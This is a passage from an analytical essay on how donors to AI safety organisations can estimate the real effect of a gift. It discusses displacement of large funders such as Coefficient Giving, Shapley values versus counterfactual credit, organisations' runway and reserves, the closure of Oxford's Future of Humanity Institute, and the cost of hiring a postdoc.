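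From 2016, Good Ventures instead gave to these charities from a budget that did not depend on the size of their funding gaps. An individual's gift would no longer change how much Good Ventures gave in total, but it could still change how Good Ventures divided the money among charities.

Matching fits the same formula if f is negative. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets and thereby attracts $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have used that money half as effectively. Here f is −0.4, and the effect is 1.4 × $1 million, less 0.4 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $1.2 million worth of bed nets. Adding the full match to the gift would give $1.4 million, which leaves out what the Gates Foundation's money would otherwise have achieved. If a matching funder would have given the same money to the same charity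 anyway, the match adds nothing.

| What the large funder does | f | Effect of a $100,000 gift, if the funder's alternative is half as good |
|---|---|---|
| Fills whatever gap remains | 1 | $50,000 |
| Withdraws half of the gift's amount | 0.5 | $75,000 |
| Gives a fixed amount | 0 | $100,000 |
| Matches the gift dollar for dollar | −1 | $150,000 |

A limit on a funder's share can work like a matching grant. Suppose a foundation will supply no more than half of a group's budget, so that the group never depends on it entirely. If others give $1 million, the foundation can give up to $1 million. Another $100,000 from a new donor then lets the foundation give $100,000 more. If the limit is a share k of the actual budget, each outside dollar lets the foundation give k ÷ (1 − k) more, which is $1 at 50% and $4 at 80%. The foundation gives this extra money only if it would otherwise give more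 than the limit allows. If it has promised half of a target rather than half of the actual budget, as Good Ventures did, its grant stays the same whether or not anyone else gives.

### Coefficient Giving and the gaps it leaves

Coefficient Giving, which advises Good Ventures, is the largest funder of AI safety. Manifund estimates that it gave about $400 million in public grants in 2025, and that the other funders in Manifund's table gave about $150 million combined. Coefficient Giving's share was therefore roughly 70%. Its own total of $351 million, which covers a somewhat different set of grants, gives nearly the same share. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, about as much as it reported for all of 2025.

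Single grants can be larger than many groups' entire budgets. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, recommended in September 2025, to expand FAR.AI's technical research team and start a fellowship and a governance team. If that grant is part of the $30 million or more that FAR.AI announced from several funders, one funder provided nearly all of the money. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* lists $23,648,000 over two years for MATS, recommended in May 2025, though the site marks this entry as having failed a check against its source.

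A $100,000 donation to FAR.AI adds about 1% to one year's worth of that grant. Coefficient Giving has already committed the money and is unlikely to take any of it back, so f is close to zero at first. When the grant comes up for renewal, Coefficient Giving's staff will presumably look at what else FAR.AI has raised, and part of the displacement may happen then.

A good group with a funding gap has not necessarily been overlooked or rejected. A member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff gave several other explanations in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, after a commenter called Scott challenged its argument. The post said that Coefficient Giving lacked people to investigate grants, and that if it hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually sit in an account for another year. Scott, who has sometimes evaluated grants for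 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied that he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He did not see how they could all have funding gaps if good grants were so hard to find. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year.

The staff member's explanations have different consequences for a donor. Some groups want a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient Giving is scarcer than money from it. A gift to one of these groups may displace no other funding and may be worth more than its face value. Other groups could use more money productively, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. A gift to one of them also displaces little, but only because Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, thinks the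 extra work is worth less than its other options. The gift will look attractive only to a donor who disagrees with that judgement or trusts another evaluator more.

Delays could also create funding gaps. A group might have found new uses for money soon after receiving a grant, and Coefficient Giving could not re-examine every grantee every few months. Or the group might be waiting for a renewal. A donation could then allow work to start sooner, but it could also reduce the grant that eventually arrives. Occasionally Coefficient Giving has just approved a large grant that closes the gap, but the news has not spread. A donor would learn more by asking the group whether it has an application pending, and with whom, than by reading its accounts.

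The shortage of grantmakers also affects v₂. If Coefficient Giving cannot investigate grants fast enough to spend what it has, the money a donor displaces may go unspent for a year. That delay makes displacement worse than it would be at a foundation with approved projects but no money left to fund them. But an organisation with too few staff to follow each grantee is less likely to notice a small gift and adjust for it. The post was a job advertisement, so it may have overstated the shortage, and the pace of spending later in 2026 suggests that Coefficient Giving found ways to move money faster.

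### An endorsed group with an open gap

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage a transition to AI far more capable than people, asked the public for donations in 2025 during a hiring round. It expected to find more good candidates than it could afford to hire. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy had both evaluated and endorsed it, and were recommending it to donors they advised. A reader asked why Coefficient Giving had not filled the funding gap with money from Good Ventures if it thought so highly of Forethought.

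Forethought's leader replied to a reader that Coefficient Giving was still keen to recommend Forethought to donors, but that Good Ventures had confirmed Forethought was not a good fit for the foundation's own preferences at the time. The leader could not give Good Ventures' reasons. The reader was satisfied because they trusted Coefficient Giving's judgement more than Good Ventures'.

The answer is useful because it separates the evaluator's opinion from the foundation's willingness to pay. A refusal that follows a favourable evaluation suggests a low f without implying a low v₁. f could still be above zero, because Forethought's existing donors might have given more, or other people whom Longview and Coefficient Giving were approaching might have filled the gap first. Good Ventures' refusal helps estimate f but leaves v₁ uncertain, since the appeal described the work as a high-variance bet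 whose value was hard to estimate.

Small projects may offer a similar opportunity for a different reason. EA Funds, which is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund with a new Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to be below $150,000. Many large funders do not make grants of that size, and EA Funds argues that whether a pilot project happens often depends on getting a first $25,000. It also warns that donors working alone tend to support groups that are easy to find, which are often the ones that least need more money. EA Funds was raising money for itself when it made this argument. It also expects most of its grants to produce little or nothing, so a donation to a small project may achieve little even if it displaces no other funding.

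### Research and political advocacy

Some donors conclude that political advocacy is now shorter of money than research, and that an additional dollar should go to advocacy. Part of their case rests on American tax law. Donors can deduct gifts to an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), but the law limits how much it may lobby and forbids it to support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Most private foundations avoid 501(c)(4)s because of the extra rules, and funders that could support them worry about their reputations. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 on lobbying, while eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying, though presumably not all of it on AI.

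A gift to a lobbying organisation costs a donor more than an equal gift to a research charity because it is not deductible. An American donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity in 2026 gets no federal deduction for the first $25,000, or 0.5% of income. The donor saves 35% of the other $975,000 in tax, or $341,250. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750, which is the most the donor could give a lobbying organisation at the same personal cost.

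If nobody else reduces their support for the lobbying organisation, its budget rises by that full amount. The research charity's budget rises by less if f is above about 34%. If a dollar spent on lobbying is as valuable as a dollar spent on research, and the money that other funders withdraw from the research charity does half as much good elsewhere, the lobbying gift does more good only if f is above about 68%. Few donors will accept that the two are equally valuable, and the comparison depends mainly on the relative value they assign instead.

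The tax categories also don't match the funding gap exactly. Several 501(c)(3) groups that campaign for stricter AI policy are short of money too, because large funders tend to avoid advocacy whatever its legal form, though Coefficient Giving has supported several policy organisations, including GovAI. Much lobbying happens in private, so outsiders find it hard to tell which lobbyists are good. A donor whose gift doesn't displace other funders' money may therefore also lose the benefit of other people's evaluations.

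### Sharing credit for a joint project

When several donors fund a project, their counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the project produced. Suppose a project needs $200,000 to produce 10 papers and would produce none with less. Two donors each give $100,000. If either had not given, there would be no papers, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10 papers. Their impacts add up to 20 papers, although the project produced only 10.

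If three donors are each willing to give $100,000 and the project needs only two of them, the other two would still fund it if one dropped out. Each donor's counterfactual impact is therefore zero (assuming that the spare $100,000 would have no other use). Their individual impacts add up to zero papers, although the project produces 10.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoids both results. It lists every order in which the contributors could have joined, records how much each one adds on joining, and takes the average. As a formula, contributor i receives

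**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]**

where n is the number of contributors, S is any group of them that excludes i, |S| is the size of that group, and v is what a group can achieve. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two donors can give in two possible orders. Donor A adds no papers when giving first and 10 when giving second, for an average of 5, and the same is true of Donor B. Three donors can give in six possible orders, and the second donor in each order completes the funding.

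| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |

Suppose the spare $100,000 does have another use, because each donor can alone fund a smaller project that yields 4 papers. Three donors can then produce 14 papers and any two can produce 10, so each donor's counterfactual impact is 4 papers. This equals the value of the next-best project, as in the displacement case where f was 1. Each donor's Shapley value is 4⅔ papers.

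Sempere prefers Shapley values because they always add up to the total, treat equivalent contributors equally and do not depend on who gave first. Donors then can't gain credit by waiting for others to commit, which is the behaviour GiveWell was trying to discourage. If Alice and Bob could each fill the gap alone, each receives half the credit, which matches GiveWell's solution of having each pay half.

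Sempere also argues that counterfactual reasoning can lead a group of donors to a worse result. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate project worth 10. If both pay for the joint project, each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15, which looks better than 10, but the separate projects would have produced 20 in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley values leads them to fund the separate projects. *Cooperative or competitive altruism* similarly argues that funders in effective altruism, the movement from which much AI safety funding grew, apply counterfactual reasoning in a way that biases them against cooperation.

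### What a donor should use to decide

The reply is that Alice has asked the wrong counterfactual question, because the result of choosing a separate project depends on what Bob does. If he would then do the same, her choice is between 15 units and 20, and she should choose the separate project. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project and cannot get it back, her choice is between 15 units and 10, and she should complete the joint project. If she instead compared an equal share of the credit for the joint project, 7.5 units, with the 10 from a separate project, she would knowingly choose the option that does less good.

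*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends the counterfactual view with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty others alone. Dividing credit equally gives that person 25 lives for joining and 50 for leaving, so leaving looks better even though it saves fifty fewer people. This is a sound objection to dividing credit equally. It is weaker against the Shapley value, which takes the person's alternative into account and credits them with 62.5 lives for joining. Sempere also notes that the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact when there is only one contributor, so Alice gets the right answer if she treats Bob's irreversible payment as part of the background.

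That repair requires knowing which funders' decisions are still open, and so does a counterfactual estimate. Coefficient Giving's current grant to a group may be fixed, but a donor who gives every year can influence the next one. Waiting for others to pay might then seem sensible for a year but lead them to wait as well. A careful counterfactual estimate includes that effect.

Shapley values have a further problem as a measure of cost. In one of Sempere's invented examples, saving a life needs a charity, an evaluator, someone to publicise the cause and a donor with $5,000. The donor's counterfactual cost per life is $5,000, but the Shapley cost is $20,000 because four parties share the credit. The Shapley cost also depends on how one counts the parties. In another example, the Shapley cost per vaccination for a charity that sends reminders is $0.40 if the Indian government counts as one contributor,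 and $2.20 if it counts as ten. A paper from a university group might involve a donor, a professor, a postdoc, a department and a computing provider. The same donation would have a different Shapley cost per paper depending on which of these counted as separate contributors.

A commenter on the defence of the counterfactual view suggested that the two sides were answering different questions: how to share credit fairly, and what to do. Two foundations that want to divide a bill, or to report their results without counting the same papers twice, have good reason to use Shapley values. A donor with $100,000 to give needs to know what each gift would change, including how other funders would respond.

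## Reserves, restrictions and the timing of spending

Even a donation that displaces no other funding adds no research until the recipient spends it. The formula for extra papers accounts for this with the factor s, the share of a budget increase spent on additional work. If a group has almost no reserves, s may be close to 1 within months. But s can stay near zero for years if the group has several years of funding in reserve or its university has stopped it from hiring, even if it eventually spends everything.

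### Runway in 2021

An organisation's runway is how long its reserves would last at its planned rate of spending:

**runway in years = (cash + pledged grants) ÷ next year's planned spending**

Larks worked this out for many of the organisations in his 2021 review, as a rough guide to how urgently each one needed money.

| Organisation, end of 2021 | Cash and pledges | Planned spending, 2022 | Runway |
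|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $11 million | $1.75 million | 6.3 years |
| MIRI | $30 million | $6 million | 5 years |
| 80,000 Hours (careers advice) | $6.6 million | $3.6 million | 1.8 years |
| GCRI | $600,000 | $350,000 | 1.7 years |
| BERI | $2.4 million | $2 million | 1.2 years |
| AI Safety Support (coaching for newcomers) | $440,000 | $650,000 | 0.7 years |

(Larks gave 6.2 years for CHAI and 5.2 for MIRI, presumably from unrounded figures.)

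If CHAI had kept to its plan, the money it had at the end of 2021 would have lasted until about April 2028. An extra $100,000 donated at the end of 2021 would therefore have paid for three weeks of work, at $1.75 million a year, more than six years later. The same gift to AI Safety Support, which did not yet have the money for its 2022 plans, could have paid for work in 2022.

CHAI did not have to keep to its plan, of course, and runway shrinks quickly when a group grows. If spending rises by a fraction g each year, a simple runway of R years becomes

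**n = ln(1 + gR) ÷ ln(1 + g)**

With R at 6.3 and spending growing 10% a year, n is 5.1 years, which fits Larks's remark that CHAI had close to five years of funding if it expanded. With spending growing 20% a year, n is about 4.5 years.

The choice of budget matters as much. CHAI spent only $1.25 million in 2021, well below its plan, because of the pandemic. Dividing its reserves by that figure instead would give a runway of almost nine years. MIRI planned to spend less in 2022 than the $7.5 million it spent in 2021, because most of its engineers had left. At the 2021 rate, its $30 million would have lasted four years instead of five. MIRI's long runway came partly from large gifts of cryptocurrency and partly from this drop in planned spending.

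A single runway figure also may not show when each grant ends. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge told Larks that its grants would end at different times between early 2022 and mid-2024. Such a group can have ample funds overall and still be unable to renew a particular researcher's contract. Larks described all his runway figures as only suggestive.

### How large a reserve should be

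Larks was not fully convinced by charities that said they needed more money in order to hold much more than about 18 months of runway. A group that has a year's reserves in December and raises another year's budget starts January with two years' funding, and it will still have one year's left when it next asks for money. He thought the group or another charity could be using the extra cash, and next year's donors could pay for next year's work. He also worried that a group with large reserves no longer has to convince anyone of its value and may drift from what its donors wanted.

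He also gave charities' reasons for holding reserves. A charity has no customers to fall back on, and it is expensive to close one and restart it because a few donors changed their minds. Long contracts give research groups a further reason. A three-year contract for a researcher who costs $120,000 a year commits the group to $360,000 on signing. That money appears in the accounts as a reserve, but the group can't use it for anything else. A gift to reserves can then lead to additional work at once, because it lets a cautious director offer the contract. FHI, the Oxford institute, planned to use a £1.62 million grant mainly to build up its reserves and make new hires, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017).

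The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 strengthened the case for reserves. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major backer of effective altruism, and his Future Fund had promised grants to many nonprofits. Some had counted on money that never came, and others faced demands to return what they had already received, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Eighteen months of runway gives a group time to look for another funder, but it does not guarantee that a professor can support a new doctoral student to the end of the degree. University groups therefore have more reason than most to keep a long runway.

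Five or six years of reserves is hard to justify on either ground unless the group plans to grow. MIRI seems to have agreed, since it ran no fundraiser that year. By contrast, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked for $400,000 to complete its target budget for 2026. If it would have spent less without the money, a gift towards that target paid for extra work that year.

### CHAI's position since 2021

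Most of CHAI's $11 million was probably a single grant to fund its next few years, rather than an unusually large reserve. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records an award of $11,955,246 over five years, made in January 2021 to renew an earlier grant. Subtracting CHAI's 2021 spending leaves about $10.7 million, close to the total Larks reported. The funder updated the award amount in 2024, so the original figure may have been slightly different.

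The grant was still generous for what CHAI was doing, averaging $2.4 million a year, about a third more than CHAI planned to spend in 2022. When CHAI began in 2016, its founder, Stuart Russell, estimated for Open Philanthropy that it could spend at least $1.5 million if fully funded. In 2021 it was fully funded and spent less than that. Lack of money did not limit CHAI that year, so more funding would probably have changed little.

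None of this describes CHAI today, because the grant's five years ended around January 2026, and a group can go from six years of runway to a funding gap when one grant expires. CHAI's *Donate* page explains how to give through the UC Berkeley Foundation but sets no fundraising target. Coefficient Giving has continued to support CHAI's interns. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists $1.05 million over two years for their stipends, software and computing, a figure last updated in May 2025. A donor can learn little from that grant about the salaries of CHAI's researchers. Before giving, a donor should ask CHAI how much of the 2021 grant remains, whether Coefficient Giving has renewed it, and what CHAI would do next year with no further gifts.

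### The Future of Humanity Institute

A group can also be unable to spend even when it has money, plans and willing candidates. Nick Bostrom founded FHI, a research institute in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, in 2005, and it did some of the earliest academic work on the risks of advanced AI. It faced one restriction on what it could study and a later one on whether it could spend at all.

In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and very little unrestricted money. Anders Sandberg, one of those researchers, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the institute took on less relevant topics to pay its bills. A European Union grant paid for research on human enhancement. Later the reinsurance company Amlin contributed £0.9 million, about a fifth of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016, for work on risk models in the insurance industry. Sandberg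 considered that research useful but not a natural fit.

Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI published 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, so its average cost per paper must have been very low. But it produced some of that work to satisfy grants. FHI complained at the time that a shortage of private donations had led it to work on scattered topics, and that private donors might hold this against it. The complaint was partly self-serving, but the reasoning is sound. An unrestricted gift might have added no papers to FHI's total and still have been valuable, because it could have let a researcher write a paper about AI instead of one about insurance.

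FHI had too little free money to work around these restrictions, so for many years each grant really did decide what somebody worked on.

After Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, FHI's funding grew substantially. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded it about £13.3 million, and the donation behind this grant was then the largest in the faculty's history. According to a copy of the funder's announcement on Longterm Wiki, the award was to run for three years, and part of it depended on successful hiring. FHI grew to around 40 staff before the pandemic, but in 2020 the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising. Sandberg reports that a large part of the grant remained unspent, because the faculty had limited capacity to process new hires even before the freeze.

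That unspent grant is the clearest example of s falling towards zero. FHI had the money and was eager to expand, but each new post needed the faculty's approval, so another £100,000 would only have added to the unspent funds. It might even have done harm, because the funder could otherwise have given the money to a group able to use it before the freeze ended.

The obstacles affected small sums too. In one case, after both the funder and the university had approved a small grant to FHI, an administrator still had to read and write 308 emails before the money reached FHI's account in the faculty. Staff began to use "the Oxford" as a joke unit for that amount of work. The grant's budget did not include this work, which took up the time of people employed to support research.

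A similar problem blocked an expansion of FHI's COVID-19 forecasts. Jan Kulveit, who led the project during the first wave, wanted to forecast the next stage of the pandemic for the whole world and found a philanthropic funder. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. The expansion never happened, even though the donor's offer had displaced no other funding and a team was ready to use it.

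The Future of Humanity Institute shrank until it closed on 16 April 2024. By June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017, and late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

People still disagree about who was to blame. Sandberg describes a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy, but admits that FHI invested too little in its relationship with the faculty. Ough found that people on the university's side complained about staff who travelled without risk assessments, and about a guest's SIM card that FHI forgot to cancel, leaving the faculty to pay. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter in which he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI manager, guessed in the discussion under Pablo's post of the report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*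 (2024), that Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty was the largest single cause. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford gave no specific reason in its public statement.

In 2021 Larks knew of the fundraising ban but heard that FHI expected to resume fundraising in the new year. Staff discussed joining the physics faculty, moving into one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but none of these plans worked. A donor who trusted the expected date would have been too optimistic. How long a group took to spend its last large grant is probably better evidence of when it will spend a new donation than its own forecast of when a restriction will end.

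FHI's AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the same restrictions and became GovAI, an independent nonprofit. It started with about $3.5 million, which it expected to last two or three years. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, as many as the whole of FHI at its peak, and it planned a larger presence in Washington for 2026. Leaving Oxford allowed GovAI to hire when it had money, which FHI could not do, but its growth also reflected an enormous rise in demand for work on AI policy over those years.

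### Spending through an outside body

A university group can get round some of these limits without leaving its university. BERI, a nonprofit, exists to make this possible by hiring engineers and assistants for academic groups. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), which announced one of BERI's first grants, for $14,838, explained that a body independent of any university could help several groups and act faster than a university could.

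BERI uses its own funds to buy what a professor asks for or to hire the person needed, so the money never enters the university's accounts. BERI lists equipment, software, food, travel and expert help as common requests that are difficult or impossible to meet through normal university channels. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* describes a 2017 grant of $403,890 to help CHAI in the same way. BERI had already organised events and built websites for CHAI, and might later hire research engineers or illustrators for it.

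Flexible money can be worth more than the average dollar because it can pay for what is missing from work the group has already funded. Suppose the invented research group, whose papers cost $100,000 each on average, has a grant that pays only for salaries, and two of its researchers are waiting for $20,000 of computing. If BERI buys the computing and the researchers finish one more paper that year, the extra paper costs $20,000, because the group would have paid the salaries anyway.

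The advantage disappears once the obstacle is gone. A second $20,000 of computing might speed up a few experiments and add a tenth of a paper, at a cost of $200,000 per paper. A donor who averaged the two purchases would calculate a cost of about $36,000 per paper, underestimating the value of the first gift and overestimating that of the second. Even the first gift is worth little if the department would have found the money elsewhere within a month.

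Large funders appear to find small, flexible grants useful. Open Philanthropy reports giving BERI $59,400 for one university laboratory, $35,000 for an Oxford governance group, $30,000 over three years for another laboratory, and $70,000 to enlarge BERI's 2024 group of academic collaborators. A foundation that gave CHAI almost $12 million would probably not make a grant of $10,000 a year unless it bought something that larger grants do not. But these grants also mean that a small donor to BERI may be filling a gap that a large funder would otherwise have filled.

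Donors can restrict a gift to one of BERI's collaborating groups. Larks guessed that this would make almost no difference for small gifts, because BERI could give that group less of its general money. He also noted that BERI rarely refuses a request from a group it supports. It chooses its collaborators carefully and then trusts them, so a donor who doubts those groups' judgement has little reason to give to BERI. BERI can pay an engineer to help a university researcher, but it can't appoint a professor or lift a hiring freeze.

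### Anthropic's listing and the money expected from it

All of this affects how soon a group can use a gift, which matters more because of how much money the field can expect. The AI company Anthropic went public in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its stock into a new public benefit fund, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. That 5% would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own.

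The value of these pledges has changed quickly. Early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. By the time the company listed, the pledge was worth about three times as much, although the founders had not increased their commitment. A fall in the share price could shrink its value just as quickly.

Other AI money is already arriving. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give about $250 million in 2026, making it the second-largest funder on Manifund's list, after Coefficient Giving. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. If 2.7% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain another $1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving was on track to commit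 in 2026.

Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if a large amount of money will reach the charities you support next year, your own donation does more good before it arrives. The new money would fund the best projects first, and a small donor who waited would have to choose among the rest. Kaufman expected to follow this reasoning in his own giving.

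The argument depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the field's funding rises. Suppose, for illustration, that this value is inversely proportional to funding, so that doubling the funding halves it, and that a donor who waits a year earns 5% interest. The table shows what a dollar kept for a year is worth, on average, compared with a dollar given now.

| The field's funding after a year | Value of waiting, per dollar |
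|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.05 |
| Doubles | 0.53 |
| Even chance of doubling or staying the same | 0.79 |
| 40% chance of doubling, 40% of no change, 20% of halving | 1.05 |

The last row is difficult for Kaufman's argument. Doubling is twice as likely as halving, yet the donor does slightly better by waiting, because a dollar is worth twice as much after a crash. A collapse in AI shares might also shrink both the field's existing funding and the new gifts, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. A donor who thinks such a collapse has even a one-in-five chance has a reason to keep some money back.

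The rise has also begun, with Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building roughly tripling between 2025 and 2026. Donors at the end of 2026 can no longer give before much of that increase, as they could when Kaufman wrote.

### Doubts about the amount, the speed and the causes

The history of philanthropy gives reason to expect less spending than the pledges suggest. Benjamin Soskis, who studies that history, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have actually given away their fortunes, though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, warned that spending charitable money well is hard and does not happen automatically. Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers is an example of this difficulty in AI safety.

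Kaufman sees an important difference from FTX. Anthropic earns revenue from a real product, and even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would have grounds to reclaim gifts from shares that employees had earned honestly. That protects money a charity has already received, but if a charity hires people this year because it expects donations next year, those donations may still not arrive.

It is also uncertain how quickly new donations will arrive. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some may then put money into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but let them choose the charities later. It can then take years for the money to reach researchers.

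A delay of months creates an opening for smaller donors. Suppose a group finds a good candidate in December but can't afford the $120,000-a-year post until April, when it expects money from new donors. A gift of $40,000 covers the first four months. If the candidate would have waited, the gift buys four months of earlier work. If the candidate would have taken a job elsewhere, the gift secures a researcher whose salary later donors then pay, so it produces much more than four months of work. If the April money never comes, the group can't pay its new employee, so the director needs either reserves or a short contract.

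Giving early also works only if the recipient spends early. If a donor hurries to give before the new money arrives but chooses a group with six years of runway, the gift only adds to the group's reserves. A group can also make good use of early money by preparing to spend later gifts well. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, raised investment in 2026 to build a supply chain for the mobile phones its recipients need, so that it could grow quickly if donations increased. A research group might similarly use a gift now to train a second supervisor.

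The new donors' choice of causes may matter most. The Associated Press reported that their hopes and plans ranged from global health and animal welfare to a children's savings programme backed by the US government, all of which compete with AI safety for money. Within AI safety, some observers expect employees of AI companies to avoid groups that criticise the industry. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, said that MIRI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, were unlikely to receive much. If so, Kaufman's argument hardly applies to them, because their funding would stay scarce and a dollar given to them in two years might do as much as a dollar today.

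Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews. A nonprofit that wants its independence to be beyond doubt may have to refuse some of that money. A gift from a donor with no ties to the company would then still be worth more to the nonprofit than the amount given.

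## What another researcher-year costs

The formula for extra papers divides a group's additional spending by c, the full cost of one more researcher for a year. In a 2011 discussion of donations to FHI on LessWrong, an online forum, people estimated that a two-year postdoc at FHI cost $200,000, or $100,000 a year. A donor could save up that amount, alone or with others, and earmark it for a new postdoc on machine intelligence. American prices have risen by nearly half since then, so $200,000 in 2011 is equivalent to almost $300,000 today. A two-year postdoc at an American university can now cost about that much or almost a third less, depending mainly on overhead.

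### A postdoc at the University of California

The University of California, whose Berkeley campus is home to CHAI, publishes its postdoc pay scale. From October 2026 a new postdoc earns at least $71,491 a year, up from $55,632 in May 2022 (UCSF, *Pay and Benefits*). The university's agreement with the postdocs' union set a new scale for October 2023 and raised it by 3.5% in each of the next three Octobers (University of California, *Compensation*, 2024). The university confirmed the last of these increases in May 2026 (University of California, 2026). Applying the same increases to the rest of the scale gives a minimum of about $74,100 in a postdoc's second year and about $85,700 at the top.

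A group may have to pay more than these minimums to hire someone AI companies also want. It must also pay for benefits, which the university charges as a percentage of salary. UC Santa Cruz's *Composite Benefit Rates Tables* lists medical insurance, payroll tax, retirement contributions and workers' compensation among these benefits. The rate for postdocs in 2026–27 is 20.3% at UCLA. UC Santa Barbara's *Composite Benefit Rates (CBR)* (2026) proposes 21.9%, or $15,657 on top of a new postdoc's salary. Santa Barbara's rate was 18.6% two years earlier. At the proposed rate, a new postdoc's benefits cost about 26% more than they did then, while the salary has risen by 7%.

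The cost also depends on the job title. Santa Barbara's proposed rate for most salaried staff is 48%. A research engineer hired as staff on a $100,000 salary would cost the group $148,000, while a postdoc on the same salary would cost $121,900.

Adding $10,000 a year for computing and travel, the allowance that one fellowship gives doctoral students, brings the cost of a new postdoc to $97,148 in the first year. Over two years, with the rise to the second step of the scale, the total before overhead is about $197,500, almost exactly the 2011 figure.

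### Overhead, gifts and grants

Overhead is the share of a grant that a host institution takes for shared costs such as buildings and administration. Institutions often quote it as a percentage of direct costs (the salaries, travel and equipment that the project itself needs), which makes it sound larger than its share of the grant. For example, GiveWell published a $339,381 budget for the first stage of a study by 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes. 3ie's indirect costs were $83,051, which is 24% of the total but 32% of the direct costs. An overhead rate of r on direct costs amounts to r ÷ (1 + r) of the whole grant, so a 50% rate amounts to a third of the grant.

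Universities usually charge a higher rate on government grants than on foundation grants. They may charge only a small fee on a gift, which comes with fewer conditions than a grant. The terms vary by university and funder, so the rates in this table are illustrative. Each row shows how long $200,000 would fund a new postdoc at $97,148 a year.

| How $200,000 arrives | Left for direct costs | Postdoc-years |
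|---|---|---|
| Gift with a 5% fee | $190,000 | 1.96 |
| Grant with overhead at 15% of direct costs | $173,913 | 1.79 |
| Grant with overhead at 50% of direct costs | $133,333 | 1.37 |

The gift buys over 40% more of a postdoc's time than the grant with the highest overhead. Funding the full two years would take about $208,000 as a gift or $296,000 as a grant at the 50% rate. The grant figure is roughly what $200,000 in 2011 is worth now, so whether a postdoc has become cheaper in real terms depends on how much overhead the 2011 figure included.

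Low overhead saves the donor money but can leave the university to pay for the postdoc's desk, payroll and visa processing. A department that loses money on each new post has a reason to approve fewer of them. More overhead might have paid for some of the administrative capacity that FHI's faculty lacked.

The hypothetical research group paid $120,000 for each additional researcher. At these salaries and benefits, that would cover a new postdoc plus overhead of about 24% of direct costs.

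### A doctoral student

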